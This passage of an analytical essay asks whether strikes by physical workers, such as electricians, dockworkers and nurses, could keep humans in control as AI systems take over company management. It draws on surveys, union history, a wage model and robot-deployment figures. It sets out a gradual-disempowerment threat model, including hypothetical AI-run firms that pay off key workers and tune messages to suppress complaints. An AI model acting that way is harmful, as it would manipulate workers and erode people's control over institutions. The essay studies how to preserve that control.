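Workers' willingness to resist may also depend on the kind of work AI takes over. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that robots in warehouses provoke less outrage than machines that sentence criminals or approve loans, because people think those decisions need a conscience. If so, workers might object more to software that fires a colleague than to a robot that replaces one.

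### What has AI changed so far?

AI's influence on language is the easiest cultural effect to measure. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that after the release of ChatGPT, people giving academic talks on YouTube began to say words that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve", more frequently.

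Many people now also turn to AI for comfort. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of surveys in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month and 15% did so daily. About 11% would consider a romantic relationship with an AI. After talking to AI, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and only 4.8% felt less certain.

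The same project's report says, in its best-known finding, that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the result differently, saying that in one round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. That is a weaker claim, because some people trust both. Those two figures alone show only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot but not their elected officials.

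The 58% may also be somewhat high. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts trust in chatbots at 50% across three survey rounds. In those rounds, 38% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that this share rose slightly each time.

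### From trusting a chatbot to obeying a boss

None of these studies measured whether people had become less willing to resist. A worker who has started saying "delve" can still go on strike. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night might still refuse to let a different AI system decide who gets sacked, just as people who love their doctor can dislike the hospital's management. Unlike a manager, a chatbot is also meant to please its user, who can close it at any time.

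The trust figures may reflect distrust of politicians more than confidence in AI, since many people had little trust in their existing institutions. In the same surveys, 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. So a worker who likes the software could still turn against the company behind it.

People are also trying to steer these changes. In the project's surveys, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% supported actively discouraging such attachments. But parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (54.5% against 42.2%), so disapproval may do little to slow their use.

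To find out whether cultural change weakens resistance, researchers would have to follow the same workers for years. They could ask the workers every year whether they would join a stoppage to keep human managers, and compare workplaces that adopted AI management early with similar ones that adopted it late. If willingness fell, researchers would still have to find out why, because workers might have changed their values, lost hope of winning, or found that the AI manager was better.

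### What if people like the result?

Suppose that in 2080 most workers think human management is as strange as trial by combat. If they are happy with this, it is hard to say what they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. A medieval bishop might have considered today's values a disaster. Few people now would agree with him, and the workers of 2080 may likewise disagree with our preference for human bosses.

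Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still study how a culture affects people's welfare, whatever they have learned to want. This approach works for beliefs that make people ill or poor, but it doesn't help much if the workers of 2080 are healthy and well paid.

How workers came to prefer AI management also matters. If they compared both kinds of management, argued about them and chose AI, it would be odd to call the result a loss. It would be different if an AI-run company had tested thousands of messages on them and kept the ones that reduced complaints. A fair test is whether workers would still hold their view after learning where it came from. Everyone learns some views in childhood that would fail this test, and children don't choose what their parents teach them, but parents seldom profit from their children's obedience as directly as a company profits from its workers'.

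Workers who accept AI management can change their minds later, as long as they can still stop the work. If they wait until robots have replaced them, it may be too late, even if accepting AI management was reasonable at the time.

### Growing hostility to AI

Public opinion in the United States is not currently moving towards acceptance of AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still about that high in 2026. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that American optimism about AI was still falling in June 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that 41% of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far.

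Americans as a whole have not become more comfortable with AI, even though use of it grew enormously over the same years. This is evidence against the idea that people stop objecting to AI once they get used to it. But much of the hostility is about jobs, and it might fade among physical workers if their wages were rising. Nearly everyone in these polls also grew up expecting to have a human boss. Workers who have only ever had an AI manager may feel differently, but there are not yet enough of them to poll.

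## Do the workers with the most leverage want to use it against AI?

AI has already raised some physical workers' earnings. In September, the public radio station KTTZ (2026) reported on Herrera, an apprentice in the Washington, D.C. electricians' union. Herrera's hours had just gone up to 60 a week at a data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Herrera earned \$43 an hour before overtime, so a 60-hour week paid at least \$3,000 with overtime, and was saving up for a home.

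Few workers have more physical leverage over the AI industry than electricians like Herrera, but their union has used its influence to help the industry build faster.

### The data-centre boom

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle were on course to spend over \$800 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record \$6.5 billion in July. By contrast, private spending on other non-residential construction was nearly 8% lower in June than a year earlier.

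The industry can't easily find enough skilled people. Fortune (2026) cites projections that AI-driven demand will require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade, while about 20,000 are likely to retire each year. The electricians' union, the IBEW, has about 900,000 members, but some projects need several times as many electrical workers as the local branch has, according to the union's *The Data Center Surge*. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026), the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said it had members on over 90% of US data-centre projects.

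These workers have structural power because their skills are scarce, and they also have strong unions. The lack of such power and unions would stop most other workers from resisting, so this group is a good test of whether workers who have both want to resist.

In 2026 their unions chose to partner with AI companies. On 11 March, North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The areas NABTU (2026) lists include apprenticeships, labour standards, safety and project approvals, but not any say in what OpenAI does with its computers. In April the alliance announced a labour agreement for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan, a project that should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople (NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026)). Agreements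 of this kind normally forbid strikes during construction, which is when the workers have leverage, so they have given up much of it.

The unions have also lobbied for the industry. Levy reports that they opposed a moratorium on new data centres in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy. In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress against any ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). In September five construction unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and a data-centre operator in a new campaign group. The group planned to start in seven states and hoped to prevent moratoriums by helping officials write standards instead (Nichols, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, 2026).

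### On the unpopular side

Most Americans oppose data centres near their homes. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% were opposed in March 2026, 48% strongly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% by July. Its figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because it let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the centres. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium.

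The unions' choice led to a public argument between union officers. In August, Don Slaiman of the IBEW's Washington branch, whose members get overtime from AI, wrote in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres if it wanted to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, the president of a union of office workers who may lose their jobs to AI, answered in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

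The AFL-CIO union federation tried to satisfy both sides. At its June convention, it passed a resolution demanding that union members build the data centres, that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs, and that employers accept limits on AI at work. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that this fell short. She wanted all the unions to meet and discuss how to build a "human-centered" technology from the start.

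Mark McManus, the pipefitters' president, gave Levy the strongest defence of the unions' position. If his union refused the work, McManus said, "the data centers would still be getting built". Contractors' figures partly support this, since only about a third of commercial construction is unionised. (The pipefitters can still be on 90% of projects if they do only part of the work on each.) Non-union firms would try to replace them, and a boycott would probably delay many projects without stopping them. But delay is expensive for companies racing one another, and they would be unlikely to sign agreements with these unions if they could do just as well without them. McManus's reasoning is also another case of the free-rider problem, this time among unions, because each can truthfully say that its own refusal wouldn't stop the building.

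The boom could also weaken the unions, even if electricians earn well from it. Stephen Lerner, a veteran organiser, argues in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that very large projects draw union members away from ordinary building work, which then goes to non-union firms. Lerner says this happened when Washington built its Metro in the 1970s and 1980s. Unions represented 80% of US construction workers at the end of the Second World War, compared with 11% now.

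Some members disagree with their leaders. *Wired*'s *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* reports on electricians who refuse the work, and Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* describes ordinary members pushing back against union leaders who embrace AI.

Nobody in this dispute was asking electricians to defend human control of an institution, since people still ran OpenAI and Oracle in 2026. The public's objections were also mostly about issues other than human control. Half the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy, and only a minority cited worries about AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while views of AI hardly changed. The electricians might react differently to a company with no humans in charge, although they would still be getting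 the overtime.

### Wages that rise before they fall

The electricians' good fortune fits an economic model in which wages rise before they collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, graphs this pattern, inspired by simulations of the path to AI that can do everything people can in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

In Korinek and Suh's model, all work consists of small tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them, starting with the easiest. The economy needs every kind of task, so the ones machines can't do limit how much the others can contribute. Automation therefore has two opposite effects on pay. It raises the value of the remaining human tasks, because they are needed to make use of plentiful, cheap machine work. It also lowers pay by pushing people out of automated tasks to compete for the remaining ones. Investment in more machines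 helps wages by making human labour scarce by comparison, so Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment.

With the values they use for their simulations, the wage is

$$w = \frac{0.5\,(1-\Phi)^2}{\left(\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do and $K$ is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers. The first row of the table is their starting point. The other rows suppose that capital doubles and then stays the same while automation continues.

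| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.19 | 63% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.67 | 37% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 10% |

Wages first rise by more than half. At 80% they are still higher than at the start, although labour's share of income has almost halved. By 90% they have fallen to just over a third of where they started, while output has more than doubled. Workers who judged their position by their pay would see no reason for alarm until quite late.

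Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If automation continues at its traditional pace, wages grow forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If machines get there in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse early and start growing again after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

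The fourth is closest to a world in which AI can think but still needs human hands, and it weakens Patel's argument that manual wages would rise. They might eventually, but first office workers would compete for manual jobs. The basic model exaggerates this problem because it treats all workers as interchangeable, when an accountant would need years of training to become an electrician. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of hard-to-replace workers can earn ever-higher wages while most workers end up much worse off.

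The workers an institution needs most are also those it has most reason to pay well. For a while they will benefit from automation that harms nearly everybody else, which makes them less likely to resist it. Their long-run position may still be getting worse, since each data centre they build adds to the computing power available for automating other work, and perhaps one day their own.

### What a thousand electricians cost

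Suppose an AI-run company plans a change that would cost each of its 100,000 workers \$5,000, or \$500 million in all. The workers could block it by striking, but only if 1,000 electricians among them join in. The company offers each electrician \$20,000 to keep working. This costs \$20 million, or 4% of the workers' total loss, and leaves each electrician \$15,000 better off after the \$5,000 loss.

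The company might spend even less. If 400 electricians can keep the power on, it needs to pay only those 400, for a total of \$8 million.

The other 99,000 workers could in theory outbid the company, since each stands to lose \$5,000 and matching the \$20 million would take only about \$202 from each of them. But to collect the money, they would have to solve the free-rider problem they already had. A union that could collect it would do better to put it in a strike fund.

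The electricians could also hold out together for more money, up to \$100,000 each if the change is worth \$100 million to the company. That would make the change more expensive, but it wouldn't give them a check on who runs the company, because they would be selling their agreement.

Money may not persuade electricians who care even a little about their colleagues. If each refusal raised the chance of stopping the change by 0.001, its expected benefit to the other 99,000 workers would be \$495,000. An electrician who valued a dollar for a colleague as much as just over four cents for themselves would therefore turn down the \$20,000. Many people probably care about their colleagues that much, but they would have to do the calculation, believe that their refusal could matter, and give up enough money to cover much of a deposit on a house.

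A company that badly needs electricians will pay them overtime to get the work done. That pay also makes them reluctant to make trouble, even if no one intends it as a bribe.

This tactic fails if the company needs to buy off too many people. Buying off 50,000 workers at the same price would cost \$1 billion, twice what all the workers stood to lose. Lee's tens of millions of scattered workers would be much harder to pay off than Cotra's few thousand.

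Employers have made bargains like this openly. In 1960 the union of dockworkers on the US West Coast gave employers wide freedom to mechanise the ports in return for about \$29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and protected the incomes of the men who stayed. The members approved the deal by a large majority, and it is hard to say they were wrong. Shipping containers then eliminated most of the work that younger men might have had.

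### Dockworkers against machines

Physical workers have fought over automation, and some have won substantial concessions. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, called off contract talks after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to let lorries in without union labour. The union demanded a large raise and much stricter limits on automation. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers walked out in its first coast-wide strike since 1977.

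They went back after three days with a provisional raise of about 62% over six years, taking top basic pay from \$39 to \$63 an hour. Automation was harder to settle, so the two sides gave themselves until January 2025. They reached a deal a week before that deadline, with another strike looming. The new contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals and let employers bring in more partly automated equipment, but tied this equipment to job guarantees for union members. Nearly 99% of those who voted approved it.

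The dockworkers' strike is the clearest recent case of physical leverage working. Employers couldn't move the ports, and one union covered nearly all of them, so ships had few other places to go. The dockworkers also kept the threat of a second strike until the employers had agreed on automation. If the union had accepted the raise as a final settlement, it would have had much less to bargain with in January.

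But the dockworkers' demands were about the machines on the docks, not about who or what would decide which ships to serve, what to charge or where to invest. A port company could hand all those decisions to software without breaking the contract.

### Hyundai, the Teamsters and the nurses

In January 2026 the carmaker Hyundai presented a humanoid robot, Atlas, and said it would start using the robots in its factory in the US state of Georgia in 2028. Hyundai's union in South Korea responded that not one robot would enter its workplaces without an agreement between the union and management. The union was claiming a share in the decision, which goes further than asking for compensation. But a company with factories in several countries can try out robots where workers have the least say, and the union could do little about Georgia, where it has no members.

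The companies that could replace drivers with driverless vehicles mostly don't employ those drivers. A taxi driver can't strike against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi firm, so the Teamsters have turned to lawmakers. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the road unless they carry a human "safety operator" (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require one in autonomous heavy trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

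The companies reply that human drivers kill people. Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, calls trucking "a very dangerous job" and thinks the union's campaign is misguided. If driverless trucks turn out to be much safer, keeping human drivers will mean more deaths, and the Teamsters will find it hard to win over the public.

Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, put the union's case more broadly to Bomey: "We get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology." That is close to a demand for human control. But the safety operator would keep a driver employed and let someone take the wheel in an emergency. Software would still determine where the truck goes and which loads it carries.

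Nurses have come closer to arguing about who makes decisions. A couple of years ago, the union National Nurses United held rallies against hospital software, including algorithms that calculated how many hours of nursing care patients needed (Hsu 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). In April 2026 its co-president Jamie Brown accused hospitals of using AI to replace nurses' clinical judgement, monitor nurses and cut staffing. Unlike most other unions, National Nurses United has also endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause data-centre construction. Almost 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York City in January 2026, mainly over staffing, benefits and safety, and the settlements included safeguards on AI and raises of about 12% over three years.

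Nurses are physical workers whom machines can't easily replace, so it is encouraging that they care about more than pay. They are well placed to notice the problem because they can see for themselves when an algorithm gets a patient's needs wrong. Under their professional standards, the judgement should also be theirs. Warehouse pickers have never had much say in which shelf they go to next, so they have less reason to be angry when software decides.

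### Why unions settle for jobs and pay

None of these unions tried to keep people in charge of the company as a whole. One reason is that many workers never thought they had a say in that. Another is the law. US employers have to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court has let them make some basic business decisions without bargaining. In a 1964 case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that investing in labour-saving machinery was among the decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control". Employers may still have to bargain over how these decisions affect workers, so that is what unions tend to fight over. Workers who struck purely over who runs the company might have no legal protection against dismissal. South Korea changed its law in March 2026 to let unions strike over business decisions that affect working conditions, which puts Hyundai's workers in a stronger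 legal position.

American car workers once sought a say over prices as well as higher pay. In November 1945 Walter Reuther led a strike at General Motors for a 30% raise, and insisted that the company not raise car prices to pay for it. If GM said it couldn't afford this, Reuther wanted it to open its books. GM treated this as an attempt to take over management's job and refused. After 113 days the strikers settled for a raise of 18.5 cents an hour and no say over prices. In 1950 the union signed a five-year contract with generous pensions and pay that rose with the cost of living, and GM kept control over production and investment.

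The workers gained a lot from that bargain, which suggests why unions keep making it. Control of a company is hard to win, and members can't spend it or easily divide it among themselves.

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public anger at data centres gives construction unions a chance to make larger demands of AI companies, on safety, job protection and how to share the profits. Winning these would be a real gain, but the demands concern how AI affects workers and don't address who gives the orders.

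### A veto is also control

Protecting jobs can also give workers control. If an employer can't install a machine until the union agrees, the union controls that decision, whatever its motive. The dockworkers may have wanted only to protect their jobs, but they can now refuse machines that port companies want to install.

A veto over robots also protects the workers' leverage. If dockworkers keep full automation out until 2030, when their contract ends, they will still be able to close the ports then, over automation or anything else. This could help humanity keep some control of its institutions even if the dockworkers only want to keep their jobs and have never thought about gradual disempowerment.

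But unions can sell their veto, as the West Coast dockworkers did in 1960. The veto also covers physical machines better than software that replaces managers, whom the union usually doesn't represent. A strong veto could even lead to the world Bricken feared, in which contracts guarantee everyone a job carrying things for a machine that makes all the decisions.

Unions have sometimes widened their aims much further. Lerner, who worked on the Justice for Janitors campaign that organised more than 100,000 cleaners, thinks unions grow when they join a cause larger than themselves. Staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, an AI developer, voted to unionise in 2026. The TUC, Britain's union federation, reports that they did so partly because they did not want their work to support authoritarianism. They are not physical workers, but they were trying to influence how their employer uses their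 work.

Builders have done this too. In 1971 residents of a Sydney suburb asked the New South Wales branch of the builders' labourers' union to help save Kelly's Bush, open land where a developer wanted to build houses. The branch refused to work on it. When the developer threatened to bring in non-union labour, workers on one of the developer's office blocks said they would leave the building half finished, as a monument to Kelly's Bush. The land is still open. The branch imposed more than 40 of these "green bans" over the next few years, usually after local people asked for one at a public meeting. The bans protected parks, old neighbourhoods and historic buildings until the mid-1970s, when the union's national leaders took over the branch and dismissed the people behind them.

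The labourers stood to gain no more from the park than other residents did, and they were refusing paid work during a building boom. So workers with strong leverage and good wages don't always side with whoever is hiring. But their leaders were unusual, and other unions may not be able to find similar ones. The boom also made refusal easier, because a labourer who turned down one site could find work on another. In 2026, most of the growth in work for American electricians was in data centres, and an electrician who refused to build them was competing for a shrinking amount of other work.

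## Would workers act before their leverage runs out?

Electricians who take the overtime today can still change their minds later, but only while somebody needs electricians. Their leverage would run out, at the latest, when AI becomes what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number without any human labour. Such systems would need robots to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and a strike could not stop them.

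### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee put this deadline decades apart in their *Asterisk* conversation. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives a less than 10% chance that it comes within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes.

They disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is more their software than their hardware, in which case better software could make existing robots much more capable. Companies also have a strong motive to train AI on the physical tasks that hold up chip production. Cotra expects AI systems facing an unexpected task to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. They might design tiny, partly biological machines instead of using robots.

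Lee thinks robot bodies are a long way off too. Robots can dance easily, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee also expects practical problems to slow everything down. Six years ago, pavement delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. Lee thinks that even after someone builds a good humanoid, making the 100 million to a billion needed would take 10 to 20 years.

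Workers also have knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable.

### Robots in late 2026

Factories around the world use a record 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but few can move to another spot and do a different job. Humanoid robots, which are built to work in places designed for people, are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Many went to research institutions or companies collecting training data, and carmakers were testing only a handful or a few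 dozen per plant.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to a December 2026 Chinese-language report by East Money.

It is less clear how many of these humanoid robots do useful work. Counterpoint estimated that 13% of first-half shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total, while over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a different estimate from the research firm SAG, which puts more than 70% in industrial and commercial uses. SAG might count robots that greet shoppers as commercial,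 but adding Counterpoint's whole service category to manufacturing and warehousing brings the total to only 37%. Other estimates are closer to Counterpoint's, including one from the research firm IDC (2026) that put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

The best-documented job is at a warehouse in Georgia, where the logistics company GXO uses a humanoid robot called Digit. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes there since 2024, and that its maker, Agility Robotics, lists three robots at the site. Over two years, 100,000 boxes is about 140 a day, which one person could probably move in a morning, though neither company has published the hours worked. Agility gives Digit's accuracy as about 98%, or roughly one mistake every fifty boxes, which someone may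 have to correct.

GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that its humanoids haven't yet earned a return and probably won't for a couple of years. He thinks businesses need better robot hands more than athletic robots (Brady, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, 2026), which supports Lee. BMW is testing a humanoid that moves car parts into trolleys, and one of its managers admits that such robots are "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

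Other results support Cotra's view. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If the robots' bodies were the same in both cases, better training alone made them about six times as successful.

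SAG expects about 60,000 humanoids to ship in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, manufacturers would have made 100 million by about 2039, a few years after Cotra's 10-year mark and well before Lee's median. But growth rarely stays so fast for so long, many of the robots would have worn out by then, and the rest would have to be good enough. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect humanoids to become universal factory helpers in the near or medium term.

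### Counting the years

Suppose workers take six years to recognise that people are losing control, three years to organise and one year to win a dispute. If AI becomes self-sufficient in 10 years, they finish just as their leverage disappears. If it takes 50 years, they finish with 40 years to spare.

The six years are a guess because nobody has measured how long recognition takes, but there are figures for organising. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that new US unions that reached a first contract took an average of 465 days to do so. Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University found in *No Holds Barred* (2009) that 37% of new unions still had no contract two years after winning their election. The campaign before the election also takes time, so three years seems reasonable for one American workplace. Organising a whole industry would probably take longer. But workers can strike without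 a contract, as Brazil's couriers did without spending years on elections.

The steps can also overlap. Workers who already have a union could skip most of the three years, bringing the total down to about seven. But workers can't recognise a loss of control before it starts. If companies don't hand over most of their decisions until 2031 and robots can replace people by 2036, workers have five years to act.

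### Losing leverage early

Long before AI is self-sufficient, an institution may need so few people that it can easily replace them if they strike. A port that employs 1,000 people has to find 1,000 replacements if they all walk out. If machines take over 95% of the work, the remaining 50 people may still be able to close the port by walking out, but the port would need only 50 replacements. If an AI system can talk a newcomer through the job by earpiece, those replacements may need only a few days' training.

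Workers who wear head cameras could also help train the robots that replace them. The recordings would show how an experienced person clears a jam or reaches an awkward bolt, the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks AI lacks. Figure's results suggest that data on human behaviour can help robots a great deal.

If workers' leverage falls to zero at a steady rate, and they need at least half of what they started with to win, they have to act by the halfway point.

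| Years until AI is self-sufficient | Years to spare after a ten-year response | Years to spare if workers need half their leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 years too late |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 15 |

The real decline might not be so steady. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Forethought tentatively estimates that it could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. If robots could do an eighth of a company's physical work and their number doubled every year, they could do all of it in three years, instead of 18 at the old rate. The workers in the example need those same three years to organise.

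### Automating sooner

A company that expects strikes has a reason to buy robots earlier. Suppose a worker costs \$60,000 a year and a robot that does the same job costs \$70,000, so the company keeps the worker. If the company comes to expect a 10% chance each year of a stoppage costing \$150,000 per worker, the expected loss is \$15,000 a year. The worker then effectively costs \$75,000, and the robot is cheaper.

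How much time workers lose this way depends on how fast robot prices fall. If prices fall by 10% a year, the company would have switched to robots within two years anyway. If they fall by 2% a year, the threat of a strike brings the switch forward by about eight years. Workers therefore lose the most time when robots improve slowly, as Lee expects, but that is also when they have the most time. Workers whose jobs no machine can do risk less by threatening to strike, because the company has no robot to replace them with.

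There is good evidence that expensive or scarce labour encourages automation. Until the end of 1964, American farms hired hundreds of thousands of Mexican seasonal workers under the bracero programme. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) found that ending the programme did not measurably raise wages for American farm workers. Farmers switched to machines where they could. A mechanical tomato harvester was already on sale, and within about five years it was picking nearly all of California's tomatoes for canning. Higher wages also seem to encourage invention. *Automating Labor* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues), a study of machinery patents, estimated that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2–5% more automation patents.

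Evidence about strikes is mostly historical. In the 1820s English mill owners, tired of strikes by their skilled spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could spin cotton without them. Roberts patented one in 1825. The historian Tine Bruland described this in 1982 as one of three cases in which industrial conflict had prompted an invention. But the machine still needed people to tend it, and the men who did so in Lancashire later built some of Britain's strongest unions. Strikes can also slow automation, as the American dockworkers' did.

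### Stocks and spare sites

An institution can also prepare to outlast a strike. In 1972 a seven-week strike by British coal miners caused widespread power cuts. In 1981 the government dropped a plan to close pits when the miners threatened to strike again, partly because coal stocks were low. Over the next three years it built up large stocks at the power stations so that it could withstand a strike. The miners walked out in March 1984 and stayed out for a year, but the power stayed on because of the coal stocks, oil-fired power stations and miners in Nottinghamshire, most of whom kept working.

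A company can stockpile coal or spare chips, but it can't stockpile nursing care or next week's repairs to a cooling system.

Spreading work across several places lets an institution keep going when one site stops, though it usually costs more, and some work, such as mining, can't move. The protection may not last. The sociologist Beverly Silver argued in *Forces of Labor* (2003) that when carmakers moved production to get away from strong unions, new ones eventually formed in the places they moved to, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. But that took decades, and an institution about to replace people with robots would need the protection to last only a few years.

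### Too early or too late

Workers who act early have the most power but the least evidence that they need to use it. A union leader who called a strike over human control in 2026 would have to explain why members should lose wages to protect something people still had. By the time the loss is obvious, the company may no longer need those members. David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is new but can't foresee the harm, and by the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

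Waiting for a middle point only partly solves the problem. If the share of workers who are convinced rises steadily from none to all while their leverage falls steadily to nothing over the same period, the best time to act is halfway through, when only half the workers are convinced and they have half their original leverage.

A short early stoppage might avoid this if it won lasting rules. Workers wouldn't have to stay ready to strike for thirty years, and the company would have less time to prepare than in a long campaign. They could strike over an already visible problem, such as software that dismisses workers with no right to appeal, and ask for wider rules during the same strike.

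### Rules that last after the leverage has gone

West German miners and steelworkers won rules of this kind in 1951. More than 90% of those who voted backed a strike for an equal say on company boards, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed to a law before they walked out. The law gave workers' representatives as many seats as shareholders on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies. It is still in force, although Germany closed its last hard-coal mine in 2018.

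But the law now covers far fewer companies. It applies only to coal and steel firms that normally have more than 1,000 employees, so a company can escape it by shrinking or changing its business. A similar law would be useless against AI-run firms, because a firm that replaced its staff with robots would be exempt just when people most needed the rule. A better rule would depend on revenue, computing power or the number of customers affected.

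Somebody also has to hold the right once the workers have gone, since a company with no employees has nobody to elect the workers' board members. The rule could transfer those seats to people whom the public elects, or let any citizen take the company to court. It would also have to cover competitors, since otherwise a firm that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't.

A contract gives workers weak protection because it expires. The American dockworkers' limits on automation last until 2030, when the union will need enough leverage to win them again. A law lasts longer, but someone still has to enforce it. It could be easier to enforce if the software's authority to run a company lapsed every year and decisions returned to humans unless a named group of people voted to renew it. That would require people who still knew how to make those decisions and a way to switch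 the software off that didn't depend on the software itself. The group might also renew the authority without reviewing it, so the rule would have to make them run the company without the software for a few days before each vote.

Ownership can last even longer. The Sydney builders' labourers lost their power to protect Kelly's Bush in the mid-1970s, but the state government bought the land in 1983, so keeping it open no longer depends on a strike. Workers with leverage could similarly ask for voting shares to be held by a public trust that couldn't sell them.

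People without leverage keep some rights. Pensioners can't threaten to stop work, yet most still receive their pensions because they can vote and sue. This protection depends on legislatures and courts that still answer to people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a state funded by AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, such a state could repeal these rights or stop enforcing them. Workers would then need to secure human control of the state as well as of their own company, which is far more than unions were asking for in 2026.
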